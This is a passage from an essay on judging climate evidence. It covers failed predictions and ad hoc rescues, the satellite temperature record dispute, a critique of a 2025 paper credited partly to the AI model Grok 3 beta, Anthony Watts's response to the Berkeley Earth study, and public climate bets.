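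Finally, the likelihoods may be little better than guesses. Climate models can supply the probability of a cooling stratosphere if people caused the warming, but there is no such model for "natural causes" in general. The sceptic can deal with this by using ranges. Suppose she puts the probability of cooling between 0.8 and 0.99 if people are the cause, and between 0.02 and 0.2 if the sun is. The likelihood ratio then lies between 4 and about 50, and her posterior between 0.5 and 0.93. Even the figures least favourable to human-caused warming raise her probability from 0.2 to 0.5. If her range of ratios had included 1, she would have learned that she didn't yet have an observation that would count against the solar explanation.

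## Decide whether a failed prediction counts against the hypothesis or an assumption behind it

For most of the 1990s, satellite data appeared to show that the air a few kilometres up was not warming, although thermometers showed that the surface was. Climate models predicted that the air at that height would warm slightly faster than the surface. Many sceptics concluded that the models were wrong, while many climate scientists suspected the satellite data. Either explanation was logically possible, because the prediction depended on both the models and the satellites being accurate.

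### What a failed prediction proves

The French physicist Pierre Duhem set out the problem in the early twentieth century. Let H be the hypothesis that greenhouse gases are warming the planet in the way the models describe. Let A₁ be the auxiliary assumption that the satellites measure temperature accurately, and A₂ the assumption that no volcanic eruption has hidden the warming. Then:

1. If H, A₁ and A₂ are all true, the satellite record will show warming.
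2. The satellite record does not show warming.
3. Therefore H, A₁ and A₂ are not all true.

At least one of H, A₁ and A₂ is false, but we can't tell which from the argument alone. Anyone determined to keep H can blame A₁ or A₂ or, if both hold up, some further assumption A₃ that nobody had thought to list.

In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper lists ways to save a theory from a bad result: adding an assumption, changing a definition, doubting the experimenter or doubting the theorist's competence. He calls the objection that defenders can always do this "incontestable", and answers it with a rule of conduct. People should accept a new assumption only if it makes the theory rule out more. An *ad hoc rescue* is a change that yields no new test and that people make only to save a hypothesis from a failed prediction.

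Popper's example of a bad assumption comes from physics. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz proposed that moving objects shrink by just enough to hide the effect. Popper wrote that their proposal had no falsifiable consequences, but later admitted in a footnote that it had some, though fewer than relativity. Other critics could make the same mistake, so they should check what else a revision implies before they call it ad hoc.

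The rule allows for ordinary mistakes. Popper thought it harmless to blame error for a single odd measurement that nobody can repeat, and he didn't count a theory as refuted until a reproducible effect contradicted it. But a person who doubts a repeatable experiment has to answer it with another experiment.

Scientists often protect a central hypothesis by revising the assumptions around it, and they are often right to. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought it a mistake to judge these revisions one at a time. He asked whether a series of revisions leads to new predictions, and whether some of them come true. If so, he called the series progressive. If the revisions only explain facts that other people have already found, he called it degenerating.

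In the 1840s, for example, Uranus was off the path that Newton's theory of gravitation predicted. Astronomers blamed the assumption that they knew all the planets, calculated where an unseen one must be, and found Neptune within about a degree of that position. When Mercury also departed from its predicted path, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it, and this time Newton's theory was wrong. Both revisions satisfied Popper's rule, since anyone with a telescope could look for either planet, but only the first succeeded. The main weakness of Lakatos's account is that he never said how many failed revisions like Vulcan people should accept before they abandon a theory.

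A usable test combines the two. A revision is permissible if the person proposing it says which assumption was false, roughly how much and in which direction this distorted the result, and what else we should observe if that is right. The revision succeeds when someone makes that further observation. Until then, the failed prediction still counts against the hypothesis. The gardener who blamed a cold summer would pass this test if the neighbours' unfed tomatoes were unusually small that year.

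### Why a believer and a doubter blame different premises

Suppose a prediction fails. Before the test, someone gave the hypothesis a probability of 0.9 and, independently, gave 0.6 to the assumption that the instrument was accurate. These numbers are invented. If both premises were true, the prediction couldn't fail. If at least one was false, it had a 0.5 probability of failing.

| Hypothesis | Assumption | Probability before | Chance of failure | Probability after |
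|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

Each value in the last column is the product of the two before it, divided by the sum of those products, 0.23. The probability of the hypothesis falls from 0.9 to 0.78, and that of the assumption from 0.6 to 0.13. This believer now thinks the instrument is probably faulty.

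A doubter who gives the hypothesis a starting probability of 0.5 and agrees about everything else will end with the hypothesis at 0.29 and the assumption at 0.43. Both people have multiplied their odds on the hypothesis by the same likelihood ratio, 0.4, so neither has given the failure too little weight. They differ in how much they lower the odds that the instrument is accurate. The believer multiplies those odds by 0.1, because a faulty instrument is almost the only way to explain the failure if the hypothesis is probably true. The doubter multiplies them by only 0.5, because a false hypothesis is also a good explanation.

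They can settle the matter by checking the instrument. If it is sound, both must give up the hypothesis, because the prediction could not have failed if the hypothesis were true and the instrument sound. If it is faulty, they return to their original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, because finding the fault removes the evidence against the hypothesis without adding any in its favour.

Nor can the believer go on blaming instruments indefinitely. Suppose five predictions fail, each depending on a different assumption with a probability of 0.6. The odds on the hypothesis shrink by 0.4 five times, which takes the believer from 0.9 to about 0.08. Each excuse was reasonable alone, but it is improbable that so many separate things went wrong. (If one bad instrument spoiled all five tests, they count as little more than one failure.)

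### The satellite temperature dispute

Since late 1978, weather satellites have measured microwaves from oxygen in the air, which indicate the air's temperature. Roy Spencer and John Christy, who later co-wrote the Department of Energy's report, turned these measurements into a climate record at the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH). In *Version 6.0 of the UAH Temperature Dataset Released*, Spencer, Christy and Braswell (2015) explain that the record needs many adjustments because it joins data from 15 satellites whose calibrations differ and whose orbits change. Different reasonable methods of adjustment give different trends.

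Between 1979 and 1995, their record for the lower atmosphere showed a cooling of 0.05 °C per decade, while the surface warmed by about 0.13 °C per decade. In 1998, Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel, of the Californian company Remote Sensing Systems (RSS), found that friction with the thin air had lowered the satellites by an average of 1.2 kilometres a year, as Down To Earth's *Skeptics lose their main foothold in the global warming debate* recounts.

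Such a small change mattered because of how UAH estimated the temperature near the ground. Each satellite looks steeply downwards and also out to the sides, where its slanting view takes in more of the high, cold air. To remove the influence of that air, UAH calculated

lower-air temperature = 4 × steep view − 3 × slanted view.

As a satellite sinks, its slanted view becomes a little steeper and takes in lower, warmer air. This added a false warming of about 0.052 °C per decade to the slanted view and 0.008 °C per decade to the steep one. The formula combined these as 4 × 0.008 − 3 × 0.052, which gave a false cooling of about 0.12 °C per decade.

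The correction easily passes the test for a permissible revision. Wentz and Schabel calculated the size of the error from the geometry, without using the surface temperatures they hoped to explain. The correction also implied that the false cooling should have been concentrated in 1979–83 and 1989–92, because an active sun thickens the upper air and increases the friction. UAH's lower-air record did cool relative to its record for the middle of the troposphere in those years.

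The National Center for Public Policy Research's *Study Challenging Validity of Satellite Global Temperature Data Flawed* (1998) rejected the correction, arguing that weather balloons agreed with the satellites and that Wentz and Schabel had ignored other errors that caused false warming. These objections were sensible, because balloons carry their own thermometers and anybody could look for the other errors. Christy accepted that the satellites were sinking but said that three other factors cancelled most of the effect, leaving a cooling of 0.01 °C per decade. Down To Earth noted that this recalculation was not yet public.

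Christy's reply was not an ad hoc rescue either. The main offsetting errors came from changes in the time of day at which the satellites passed over and in the temperature of the warm calibration target each one carries. Mears, Schabel and Wentz (2003), in *A Reanalysis of the MSU Channel 2 Tropospheric Temperature Record*, found that the target's temperature did affect the measurements, but they disagreed with Christy about how much. Working from the raw data, they calculated that the middle troposphere warmed by 0.097 °C per decade from 1979 to 2001. That was about 0.09 °C per decade more than Christy and Spencer had found, mostly because the two teams corrected for the target's temperature differently.

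The next big correction concerned the time of day at which satellites took their measurements. A satellite that used to pass over in the early afternoon may arrive later each year, when the ground is cooler, and so record a cooling that hasn't happened. *Discrepancies between surface and lower troposphere temperature trends resolved*, a summary from the Swiss academy of sciences (SCNAT), reports that in 2005 Carl Mears and Wentz discovered that UAH had applied its correction for this drift in the wrong direction. UAH acknowledged the mistake and fixed it.

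| Revision | Trend before, °C per decade | Trend after |
|---|---|---|
| 1998, Wentz and Schabel correct UAH's record for sinking | −0.05 | +0.07 |
| 1998, Christy adds the offsetting errors | +0.07 | −0.01 |
| 2005, UAH fixes its time-of-day correction | +0.086 | +0.12 |
| 2015, UAH changes most of its methods | +0.140 | +0.114 |
| 2017, RSS revises its own time-of-day correction | +0.134 | +0.174 |

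(The rows cover different periods, so only the change within each row is comparable.)

The balloons were a weaker check than they had seemed. The climatologist Gavin Schmidt explained in *Et Tu LT?* (Gavin, 2005) that most of the balloons in the comparison flew at high latitudes, while UAH's error was mainly in the tropics. Their daytime readings also had a bias that hid some of the warming. The argument from balloons therefore also depended on auxiliary assumptions about where the balloons flew and how accurate their readings were.

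Schmidt also described a good test of whether the models or the satellites were at fault. When the tropical surface warms for a month or two, the air above it should warm more, and slow drifts in a satellite's orbit can't affect changes that quick. The models and the satellites agreed over months. Over decades, the RSS record still agreed with the models but the UAH record from before the 2005 fix did not, which pointed to a slow error in UAH's data. A sceptic could reply that the atmosphere may respond differently over decades.

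However, Schmidt then treated RSS's agreement with the models as a sign that its record was more realistic. That may be reasonable for someone who already trusts the models, like the believer with a prior of 0.9. But people who choose a record because it agrees with the models can't then use it as independent evidence for the models.

Schmidt quoted a sceptic who would not put much faith in climate models "as long as weather satellites show that the atmosphere is not warming". This comes close to stating in advance what would change the sceptic's mind, and by then even UAH's satellite record showed warming. Yet a 2011 letter to *Nature*, which the Independent Institute reproduces, still maintained that the atmosphere had shown no warming trend, and concluded that something must be very wrong with the thermometers on land.

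### What the satellite groups still disagree about

By 2015 the UAH and RSS trends were almost the same. Then UAH lowered its trend and RSS raised its own, each in the direction that the group's critics would have predicted. That is a good reason to look for outside checks, though it doesn't show that either group cheated.

Mears and Wentz (2017), in *A Satellite-Derived Lower-Tropospheric Atmospheric Temperature Dataset*, show how much the satellite warming trend depends on the time-of-day correction. They tried three estimates of how temperature varies over a day, and also no correction. The warming over land ranged from 0.02 to 0.33 °C per decade. They then adjusted each estimate until satellites flying at the same time agreed, and the range shrank to between 0.17 and 0.22 °C per decade. This strongly supports their method, because the adjustment didn't require agreement with the surface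 record or with any model's warming trend.

They also compared the satellites with four balloon datasets. All four balloon trends fell below the new RSS trend and above the new UAH trend. The true trend may well be between the two satellite trends, though Mears and Wentz warn that the balloon trends are at least as uncertain as the satellite ones.

The two groups no longer disagree about the original question, whether the lower atmosphere is warming. Spencer (2026) gives UAH's trend from January 1979 to May 2026 as 0.16 °C per decade. *Tropospheric Warming Over The Past Two Decades* (2017) examined six satellite datasets for the middle troposphere, and every 20-year trend in them was positive.

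The discrepancy is harder to resolve in the tropics. Mears and Wentz checked their record against water vapour over the tropical oceans, which rises and falls with temperature, and found that even RSS may show too little warming there. But the check assumes that relative humidity stays roughly constant as the planet warms. That assumption rests partly on climate models, so a sceptic who distrusts the models needn't accept it. *A potential explanation for the global increase in tropical cyclone rapid intensification* also cites a finding by Keil and colleagues that models, on average, warm the upper troposphere too much for a given warming lower down. Improving the satellite record has therefore not removed the whole discrepancy, and anyone who still blames the data for the rest should name another error and estimate its size.

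If the models are wrong about the tropics, the error is in how they move heat upwards or in some other part of their physics. That error could affect their estimates of climate sensitivity (claim 3). It would not count against claim 2, because models predict the tropical hotspot whatever causes the warming.

Successful predictions can mislead in a similar way, because two errors may cancel. *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* describes models that reproduced the loss of Arctic sea ice, but only in simulations where the planet warmed more than it actually did. Climate scientists who credit those models for matching the ice loss should also count the excess warming as an error.

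### Auditing a claimed refutation

*A Critical Reassessment of the Anthropogenic CO₂-Global Warming Hypothesis* (Grok 3 beta, Cohler and colleagues, March 2025) went much further than the satellite sceptics had. It concluded that natural causes explain the observed trends, "falsifying the hypothesis". The first author, Grok 3 beta, is an AI model made by xAI, and the human authors are Jonathan Cohler, David Legates, Willie Soon and Franklin Soon.

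Some critics attacked how the paper was produced. Science Feedback's *What is peer-review?* points out that the journal accepted it in 12 days and has the declared aim of publishing work that contradicts the IPCC. AFP reporter Jacob adds in *Experts warn ‘AI-written’ paper is latest spin on climate change denial* that the editor is Hermann Harde, whose research the paper relies on. The human authors say in the paper that Grok revised its assessment after they told it that it had left out work by Harde and Soon, but they did not publish their prompts.

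They replied, in Camp Constitution's *Scientists Demand Retraction of AFP Article, Challenge Critics to Public Debate*, that nobody asks human scientists to reveal their thoughts. But prompts are instructions, and readers need them to judge whether the authors led the model to its conclusion. Grok's account on X later disowned the paper, which the authors blamed on an outdated version. Whether Grok endorses or disowns the paper is not evidence about the climate.

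These criticisms are good reasons to distrust the paper, but they don't show which of its tests fail. Contrary to Science Feedback's argument, a single paper could in principle outweigh decades of evidence, if it reported a repeatable effect that human-caused warming rules out. Each test in the table would count against a particular premise, and only if a further assumption held.

| What the paper reports | Premise it would hit | Assumption it needs |
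|---|---|---|
| People supply 4 per cent of the carbon entering the air each year, and a molecule of carbon dioxide stays there for about four years. | People caused the rise in carbon dioxide. | How fast carbon moves through the air determines how much builds up. |
| Carbon-13 has fallen less than coal and oil alone would imply. | The same. | The air does not swap carbon with plants and the sea. |
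| Carbon dioxide kept rising in 2020, although emissions fell by 7 per cent. | The same. | So small a cut would be visible. |
| Temperature changes 6 to 12 months before carbon dioxide does. | Carbon dioxide causes warming. | The influence runs only one way. |
| Models warm by 0.25 °C per decade and UAH's record by 0.13. | High climate sensitivity (claim 3). | UAH's record is right, and so are the forcings in the models. |
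| Model runs barely match temperatures month by month. | The models' physics. | A good model would get the dates of El Niños right. |
| Arctic sea ice has been stable since 2007. | The models' forecasts of ice loss. | 2007, a record low at the time, is a fair place to start. |
| American reference stations show no significant trend from 2005 to 2023, and raw rural data show less warming than adjusted data. | The surface has warmed (claim 1). | The United States stands for the planet, and raw data contain no false cooling. |
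| Some reconstructions of the sun's output match temperature better than carbon dioxide does. | People caused most of the warming (claim 2). | Those reconstructions are right, and clouds amplify the sun's effect. |

The tests about carbon would be the most damaging if they worked. *Latest Use of AI* (thinc.blog, 2025) reports that Grok, when asked about the paper, correctly answered that the cumulative total matters and not the yearly flow. The average guest may leave a hotel after three nights, but to know whether the hotel is filling up, we have to compare arrivals with departures.

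The paper's own figures rule out the oceans and land as the net source of the increase in atmospheric carbon. The air has gained 298 billion tonnes of carbon since 1750, while people emitted 2,000 billion. The second figure appears to be tonnes of carbon dioxide, which would make it several hundred billion tonnes of carbon. On either reading, people emitted more than the air gained, so the oceans and land must have absorbed more carbon than they released.

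The test using 2020 was too weak to show anything. Emissions fell by 0.7 billion tonnes of carbon, equivalent to at most 0.33 parts per million in the air, and according to the paper, the El Niño of 1998 released about seven times as much. The paper's figures also imply that warming caused little of the rise in carbon dioxide. If 0.1 °C of warming releases 0.2 parts per million, 1 °C would account for only 2 of the 140 parts per million added since 1750.

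The comparison with UAH raises a real question about sensitivity, as the satellite dispute did. But Grok 3 beta and colleagues list UAH's record as "unadjusted" data, although UAH adjusts it for drifting orbits, calibration and much else. They also don't compare the models with RSS's higher trend. Even UAH's record shows about half a degree of warming over four decades, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's suggestion that adjustments to thermometer data created most of the warming.

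The solar test is the only one that offers another cause. It is based on work by Soon, which Schmidt told Jacob relies on a single outlying reconstruction that researchers had re-examined and found to be "completely made up". If so, the test is invalid. A defender could use another of the 27 reconstructions that the paper mentions, but would still have to explain the size of the effect. The paper puts the sun's direct effect at 0.1 to 0.2 °C and relies on clouds to raise it to between 0.5 and 0.8 °C. Elsewhere it argues that clouds may dampen the warming from carbon dioxide. Both could be true if cosmic rays affect clouds, as the paper suggests, but it doesn't test this. It also doesn't discuss the cooling of the upper stratosphere.

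Proponents of the solar explanation could still test it properly. They would have to choose one reconstruction of solar output now, say how strongly clouds amplify the sun's effect, and publish the temperatures they expect over the next two solar cycles. At present they can choose among 27 reconstructions after seeing the temperatures, so it isn't surprising that some fit.

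## Make the commitment binding: public promises and bets

A defender of the solar explanation who published such a forecast could still dispute the temperatures later recorded. Public promises and bets make this harder, because people risk looking foolish if they break a promise and owe money if they lose a bet. The best-known promise in the climate dispute came from Anthony Watts, who runs the sceptical blog Watts Up With That? and used to present the weather on television. In March 2011 he wrote that he would accept the result of a new study of the thermometer records, whatever it was, but he rejected the result when it came out seven months later.

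### The Berkeley Earth study

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, started the study because he doubted the existing records. The groups at NASA, NOAA and in Britain had used between 12 and 22 per cent of the roughly 39,000 available land weather stations, and critics suspected that the chosen stations had warmed more than the rest. This could have happened by accident, because a group that prefers long records may end up with many stations that once stood outside a city and are now inside it. In early 2010 Muller and his daughter Elizabeth founded a project to address what Berkeley Earth calls "the major concerns of skeptics".

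The project's funding gave neither side an easy reason to dismiss it. *Statement to the Committee on Science, Space and Technology* (Muller, 2011) lists $150,000 from the foundation of Charles Koch, an oil billionaire who supports libertarian causes, and $100,000 from a climate fund that Bill Gates created.

Watts and his volunteers had inspected American weather stations and found that most failed NOAA's own standards, often because they stood near buildings or in car parks. He suspected that this had exaggerated the recorded warming. According to Carbon Brief's *Sceptics make BEST U-turn as study indicates warming* (2011), he visited the Berkeley team and helped them choose stations. In a post on 6 March 2011, he promised to accept the team's findings "even if it proves my premise wrong" (quoted in logicman, *Watts, Surface Stations and BEST*, 2011).

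His support weakened within weeks. When an early account of the findings leaked, he dismissed it, saying the data came only from Japan. He then had to apologise, because they came from a random sample of stations around the world. On 31 March Muller told a committee of the House of Representatives that this sample, about 2 per cent of the stations, had warmed by about 0.7 °C since 1957, much as the earlier groups had found. He also said that poor American stations had warmed no more than good ones. The good ones had warmed slightly more, by 0.009 ± 0.009 °C per decade, which is consistent with no difference.

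Muller praised Watts's survey, which had made the comparison possible, and said repeatedly that the findings were preliminary. Watts still sent the committee an objection. Curry (2011), in *Congressional Hearing on Climate Change*, understood him to be objecting to Muller's public statements about unfinished work when nobody else could yet see the data. The complaint was reasonable, since Muller himself could not yet explain why his uncorrected data agreed so well with the other groups' corrected data.

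In October 2011 Berkeley Earth released its data and four papers it had submitted to journals. RealClimate commented that the press release might as well have announced "Man Finds Sun Rises At Dawn", because the new temperature record matched the existing ones so closely.

### Watts's reasons for rejecting the result

Watts gave two main reasons, in posts quoted in *The BEST Kind of Skepticism* (dana1981, 2011). The first was that the papers had not been peer reviewed, and that by publicising them the team had "circumvented the scientific process in favor of PR". The second concerned the paper on station quality, which he called "fatally flawed". It compared good and poor stations from 1950 to 2010, but Watts considered his station ratings reliable only for about the last 30 years.

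He was not alone in disliking the publicity. Carbon Brief reports that in April he had featured a comment by Peter Thorne of NOAA's climate data centre that the project was "seriously compromised" by seeking attention before peer review. Judith Curry, a co-author of the papers, supported issuing a press release but wrote in *BEST(?) PR* (Curry, 2011) that the spin had caused unnecessary controversy.

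But Watts had promised to accept "whatever result they produce", and the extract contains no condition about journals. If his only concern was peer review, he could have said in October that he would accept the result once a journal did. He has also been less strict with his own work. *Watts et al.: Temperature station siting matters* (Curry, 2015) describes how he presented an analysis of American stations at a conference in December 2015, with a press release.

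The objection about the 30 years is better. A station that stands in a car park today may have stood in a field in 1955, so its present rating is a poor guide to its early readings. Unlike an ad hoc rescue, this objection can be tested, because anyone can compare the stations again using only the later years. dana1981 replied that the 60 years obviously include the last 30. That is true but doesn't answer Watts, because a difference that appears only in the last 30 years will look smaller over all 60.

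Stephen McIntyre, a sceptic who had spent years checking climate scientists' statistics, compared temperature trends at poor and good stations in Climate Audit's *First Thoughts on BEST* (2011). From 1950, the trends were almost the same, at 0.16 and 0.15 °C per decade. From 1979, they were 0.27 and 0.22. He warned that this was a coarse average, because the two kinds of station are not spread evenly over the country and some regions have warmed faster than others. When he allowed for location, poor rural stations still had a trend 0.08 °C per decade higher than good rural ones, but in cities the difference almost vanished.

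McIntyre's figures therefore give Watts some support. But Watts had recently co-written a paper, Fall and colleagues (2011), that did look at 30 years, and according to logicman it found no obvious effect of siting on the temperature trend. (A reader of logicman's post recalled that the paper had found errors in the daily highs and lows, which cancelled in the average, perhaps by luck.) The 2015 analysis concluded instead that well-sited American stations had warmed since 1979 at about two-thirds of the rate in NOAA's official figures. Even if that is right, those stations still warmed, and the contiguous United States covers less than 2 per cent of the planet.

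In a passage that a reader quotes under Curry's post *Berkeley Surface Temperatures*, Watts also said that sceptics had never doubted the warming itself, only its "magnitude and causes". But a reader of thinc.blog's *spinning and armwaving deniers decide how best to deny best* (2011) found a 2010 report in which Joseph D'Aleo and Watts claimed that nobody could credibly assert any significant warming in the twentieth century. Watts may have changed his mind about claim 1, which would be to his credit, but then he should have found the new record easier to accept.

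A year later Watts gave another reason in an interview with the American broadcaster PBS, *Climate Change Skeptic Says Global Warming Crowd Oversells Its Message* (Michels, 2012). He complained that Muller's record went back to about 1750, and he thought the early readings were unreliable because before 1890 people hung thermometers under trees, on the north side of houses or out in the sun. Those readings may be unreliable, but this has no bearing on the trend since 1950 or on whether car parks have distorted it. In the same interview he agreed with Muller that "global warming exists" and said that carbon dioxide's share of it was an open question.

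So Watts broke his promise as worded, but the wording was poor. He had not said what his premise was, which years would test it, or how close the good and poor stations would have to be. He could have written, "Once a journal has accepted the paper, if the good American stations show at least 90 per cent of the warming since 1979 that the poor ones show, I'll stop saying that bad siting has exaggerated the trend." On McIntyre's coarse figures the good stations showed only 81 per cent, so the more precise promise would also have protected Watts, by letting him keep his premise without breaking his word.

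McIntyre, who had made no promise, reacted better. He wrote that he had never disputed that the planet had warmed since the nineteenth century, and compared the project to a business audit, which is useful even though nearly all audits confirm the accounts. He criticised the station paper, said which parts he hadn't yet read, and put his own code online.

### Muller's announcement

In July 2012 Muller went further in a New York Times article, *The Conversion of a Climate-Change Skeptic* (Muller, 2012). He called himself a converted sceptic and concluded that humans were "almost entirely the cause" of the warming. This was stronger than the IPCC's claim in 2007. He based it on a paper he had only just put online, and Gavin Schmidt thought it odd to announce a paper in a newspaper opinion piece (*Let the games begin!*, Gavin, 2012).

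Muller's record of land temperatures now went back to 1753. Temperatures had risen by about 1.4 °C in 250 years, including 0.8 °C in the last 50. He compared the shape of this rise with simple mathematical curves, solar activity and world population growth, and found that carbon dioxide matched it best by far. He found no trace of the sunspot record in the temperatures.

"Conversion" slightly overstates how much Muller's views changed. Scientific American's *I Stick to Science* reports that he was already convinced that climate change was real, potentially dangerous and probably caused in part by humans when he was criticising the temperature records. He had doubted the evidence for claim 1 more than the claim itself. On claim 2 he moved from "in part" to "almost entirely", which is still a big change.

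Muller also wrote that, to be taken seriously, any rival explanation had to fit the temperatures "at least as well as carbon dioxide does". This condition is useful because anybody who favours the sun or an ocean cycle can try to meet it. But cycles fitted to the temperature record, like those of 20 and 60 years, meet it too easily. Muller's own case has a milder form of the same weakness, because many things have grown since 1753, and he admitted that a good match doesn't prove causation.

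Muller kept many of his other doubts. He wrote that much, perhaps most, of what people attribute to climate change was speculative, exaggerated or wrong. He denied that global warming had caused Hurricane Katrina or that polar bears were dying because of shrinking ice, and thought it possible that the planet had been as warm a thousand years ago. Most of these doubts concern claim 4, about harm, which a record of past temperatures could not settle. He changed his mind only about the claims he had tested, which is what one should hope for.

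In August, Donald (2012) reported in *The BEST is yet to come* that Muller was confident the project would eventually bring sceptics and mainstream scientists closer to agreement. Watts gave his PBS interview the next month.

### What a bet adds

Two people making a bet have to settle most of what Watts left open. They need to name a dataset, the dates and the result that decides the winner, or neither will know what they are risking. Mark Boslough, who organised a session on climate betting at a large scientific conference in 2016, wrote in HuffPost that a bet is a contract and needs terms that are "well-defined, simply stated, and unambiguous". Each side will also notice if the other tries to change the terms.

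Betting money on a prediction discourages exaggeration. A sceptic who tells an audience that the planet is about to cool loses no money by being wrong, but may hesitate to bet $10,000 on it. The same applies to a campaigner who says that the Arctic will soon have no summer ice.

The odds that people accept also reveal something about what they believe. Suppose a woman stakes £1 at odds of k to 1. If she is right she wins £k, and if she is wrong she loses her £1. If p is the probability that she is right, her average gain is

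p × k − (1 − p) × 1,

which is zero when p = 1 / (k + 1). If she cares only about the money, she should accept the bet when her probability is higher than this and refuse when it is lower. Somebody who accepts even money (1 to 1) therefore gives the outcome at least a 50 per cent chance. Somebody who insists on 4 to 1 or better gives it about 20 per cent.

In 2004 the American climatologist Richard Lindzen, a prominent sceptic, said he was willing to bet that the climate would cool over the next 20 years. The climate modeller James Annan took him up on it. According to a *Nature* report quoted in *Climate bets*, Annan said that Lindzen wanted odds of 50 to 1, so that he would win $10,000 if temperatures fell and pay only $200 if they rose. By the formula, someone who makes that bet gives cooling about a 2 per cent chance, an estimate most climate scientists could have agreed with.

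Annan and Lindzen never made the bet, so the inference is a little unfair to Lindzen. People may accept less than they first demand, and they sensibly ask for better than break-even odds when they dislike risk or doubt that the other side will pay. Even so, someone who thought cooling more likely than warming should have been glad to bet at even odds. Annan also failed to agree terms with six or seven other prominent sceptics.

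Refusing a bet altogether is weaker evidence. Myron Ebell, a think-tank director who had attacked climate models, told Waldman (2018), in *Scientists bet $10K on the climate. Guess who lost*, that he had no money to bet. Some people also disapprove of gambling. Climate scientists have also refused bets, as Noel Keenlyside and his colleagues did when RealClimate's writers offered to bet against their 2008 forecast.

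### The climate bets and what went wrong

People have made many climate bets. The table lists the main ones, most of them from Gavin Schmidt's survey *Don't climate bet against the house* (Gavin, 2021) and the comments under it.

| Bet | Terms | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh Ellsaesser and James Hansen, 1989 | $100 on whether there would be a new temperature record within three years | 1990 set one, and Ellsaesser paid. |
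| Annan against Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, 2005 | $10,000 that 2012–2017 would be warmer than 1998–2003 in NOAA's data | It was warmer by 0.25 °C. They have not paid. |
| Annan against David Whitehouse, 2008 | £100 that at least one year from 2008 to 2011 would beat 1998 in HadCRUT3 | None did, and Annan lost. |
| Roger Cohen and Richard Grossman, 2008 | $5,000 on whether 2017 would be cooler than 2007 | Cohen, who had bet on cooling, conceded two years early. |
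| Chris Hope against Ian Plimer and Alan Rudge, about 2011 | £1,000 each that 2015 would be warmer than 2008 | It was warmer by about 0.32 °C, and Hope won. |
| Dana Nuccitelli and Rob Honeycutt against Pierre Gosselin and his readers | Money for charity if 2011–2020 was warmer than 2001–2010 in satellite data | It was warmer. Gosselin paid, but many readers did not. |

Annan's bet with Mashnich and Bashkirtsev, two solar physicists from Irkutsk, was the best designed of these bets, although nobody held the money. The physicists expected the Earth to cool, so the bet tested their own forecast. It compared average temperatures over two six-year periods, and the first began with the very hot El Niño year of 1998, which made it harder for Annan to win. The two averages might have differed by 0.06 to 0.09 °C through random variation alone, and the measured difference was about three or four times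 that.

Annan announced his victory in 2018. He told Waldman that Bashkirtsev wanted a new bet instead, for $100,000 over another eight years. Annan refused because he didn't think he would ever be paid. He wrote that this risk had been "the biggest uncertainty right from the start", and that he had hoped the two physicists would value their reputations more than the stake.

Sceptics are not the only people who fail to pay. Annan and two others bet the American climate blogger Joe Romm that the Arctic would not become essentially ice-free in summer as soon as Romm expected. They won, but had not been paid by early 2021. Schmidt concluded that if people can bet without intending to pay, a bet no longer shows whether they believe what they say. The remedy is to have a third party hold both stakes from the start. A reader of Schmidt's survey had done this with a bet on the 2021 American presidential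 inauguration, in which a neutral person held both sides' cheques and the winner got the money.

**The choice of dataset may have decided one bet.** In 2008 Annan bet the sceptical science writer David Whitehouse £100 that a new record year would come by 2011. (Waldman describes the bet as being about 2010 alone.) A reader of Schmidt's survey recalled that the two chose the HadCRUT3 dataset and that *More or Less*, a BBC radio programme about statistics, umpired the bet. In HadCRUT3, 1998 was 0.55 °C above the baseline, and 2010, the warmest of the four years, was 0.48 °C above it, so Annan lost. According to the same reader, he would have won with any other surface dataset. HadCRUT3, like its successor, had few stations in the Arctic.

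Whitehouse won fairly, since both men had agreed to the dataset. But his win is better evidence about HadCRUT3 than about the climate. Two people who want to bet on global temperature could use the average of several datasets, or agree to cancel the bet if the datasets disagree.

**Noise could decide the result.** Hope, a climate economist, offered his bet that 2015 would be warmer than 2008 at a conference of sceptics in Cambridge. Plimer and Rudge unwisely accepted even odds. *A climate scientist and economist made big bucks betting on global warming* (dana1981, 2016) points out that a strong La Niña had made 2008 the coolest year since 2000. If 2008 was 0.1 °C below the trend, and years typically scatter by the same amount, 2015 had about an 84 per cent chance of being warmer even with no further warming. With steady warming of 0.2 °C per decade, the chance was about 99 per cent. The likelihood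 ratio is only 1.2, so Hope's win was very weak evidence of warming, although the size of the temperature difference did provide evidence.

By then Hope was not taking a risk, because he had made an opposite bet with Annan, who gave him 4 to 1 against 2015 being cooler. Hope calculated that he would gain £1,334 if 2015 was warmer and £1,333 if it was cooler. Those amounts need odds of 5 to 1; at 4 to 1, a stake of £666 would have left him with about £660 if 2015 had been cooler. At either odds he would have made money whatever happened, so his bets are no evidence of what he believed. Annan's bet is evidence of his beliefs, because at 4 to 1 he was risking £4 to win £1, which makes sense only for someone at least 80 per cent sure that 2015 would be warmer.

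Two Swedish bloggers handled noise better by splitting their bet into four five-year periods with rising stakes, because they expected the first period to be mostly noise. They bet on whether NASA's data would show a trend above or below 0.15 °C per decade. The sceptic, Per Welander, won the first period and lost the second. He then died, and his opponent cancelled the rest.

A bet can also be too safe to test anything. In 2016 Boslough offered $25,000 that the average temperature of the 30 years ending in 2017 would be higher than that of any earlier 30 years. This average would be higher than the one for the 30 years ending in 2016 if 2017 was warmer than 1987, the year it replaced. Even a sceptic who thought warming had stopped in 1998 would have expected to lose, so refusing this bet was no sign of insincerity.

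In 2007 Scott Armstrong, a marketing professor who specialised in forecasting, challenged Al Gore to bet on temperature forecasts. As Boslough describes the terms, a climate model would forecast the yearly temperature at ten weather stations, up to ten years ahead, but Armstrong named neither the model nor the stations. The scoring favoured Armstrong, because climate models aren't designed to forecast the temperature at single places. Gore declined, and two years later Armstrong began reporting on an imaginary version of the bet.

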